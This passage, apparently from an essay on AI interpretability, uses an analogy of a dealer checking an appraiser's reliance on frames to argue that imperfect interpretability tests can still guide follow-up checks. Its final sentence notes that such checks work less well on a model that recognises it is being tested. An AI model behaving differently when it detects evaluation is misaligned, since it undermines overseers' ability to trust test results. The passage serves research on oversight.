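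Nanda also values interpretability as a source of ideas about strange behaviour, which researchers can then confirm in other ways. A test doesn't have to be very accurate for this purpose. Suppose the dealer had used the best test in the table, and the probability that Nora relied on frames was 90% after it flagged her. If he had then sent twenty reframed paintings to the laboratory, and she had been right about all of them, the probability would have dropped to about 1 in 64,000. The flag would have been wrong, but he could have used it to decide which paintings to check. This kind of follow-up is less useful with a model that can recognise it as a test.
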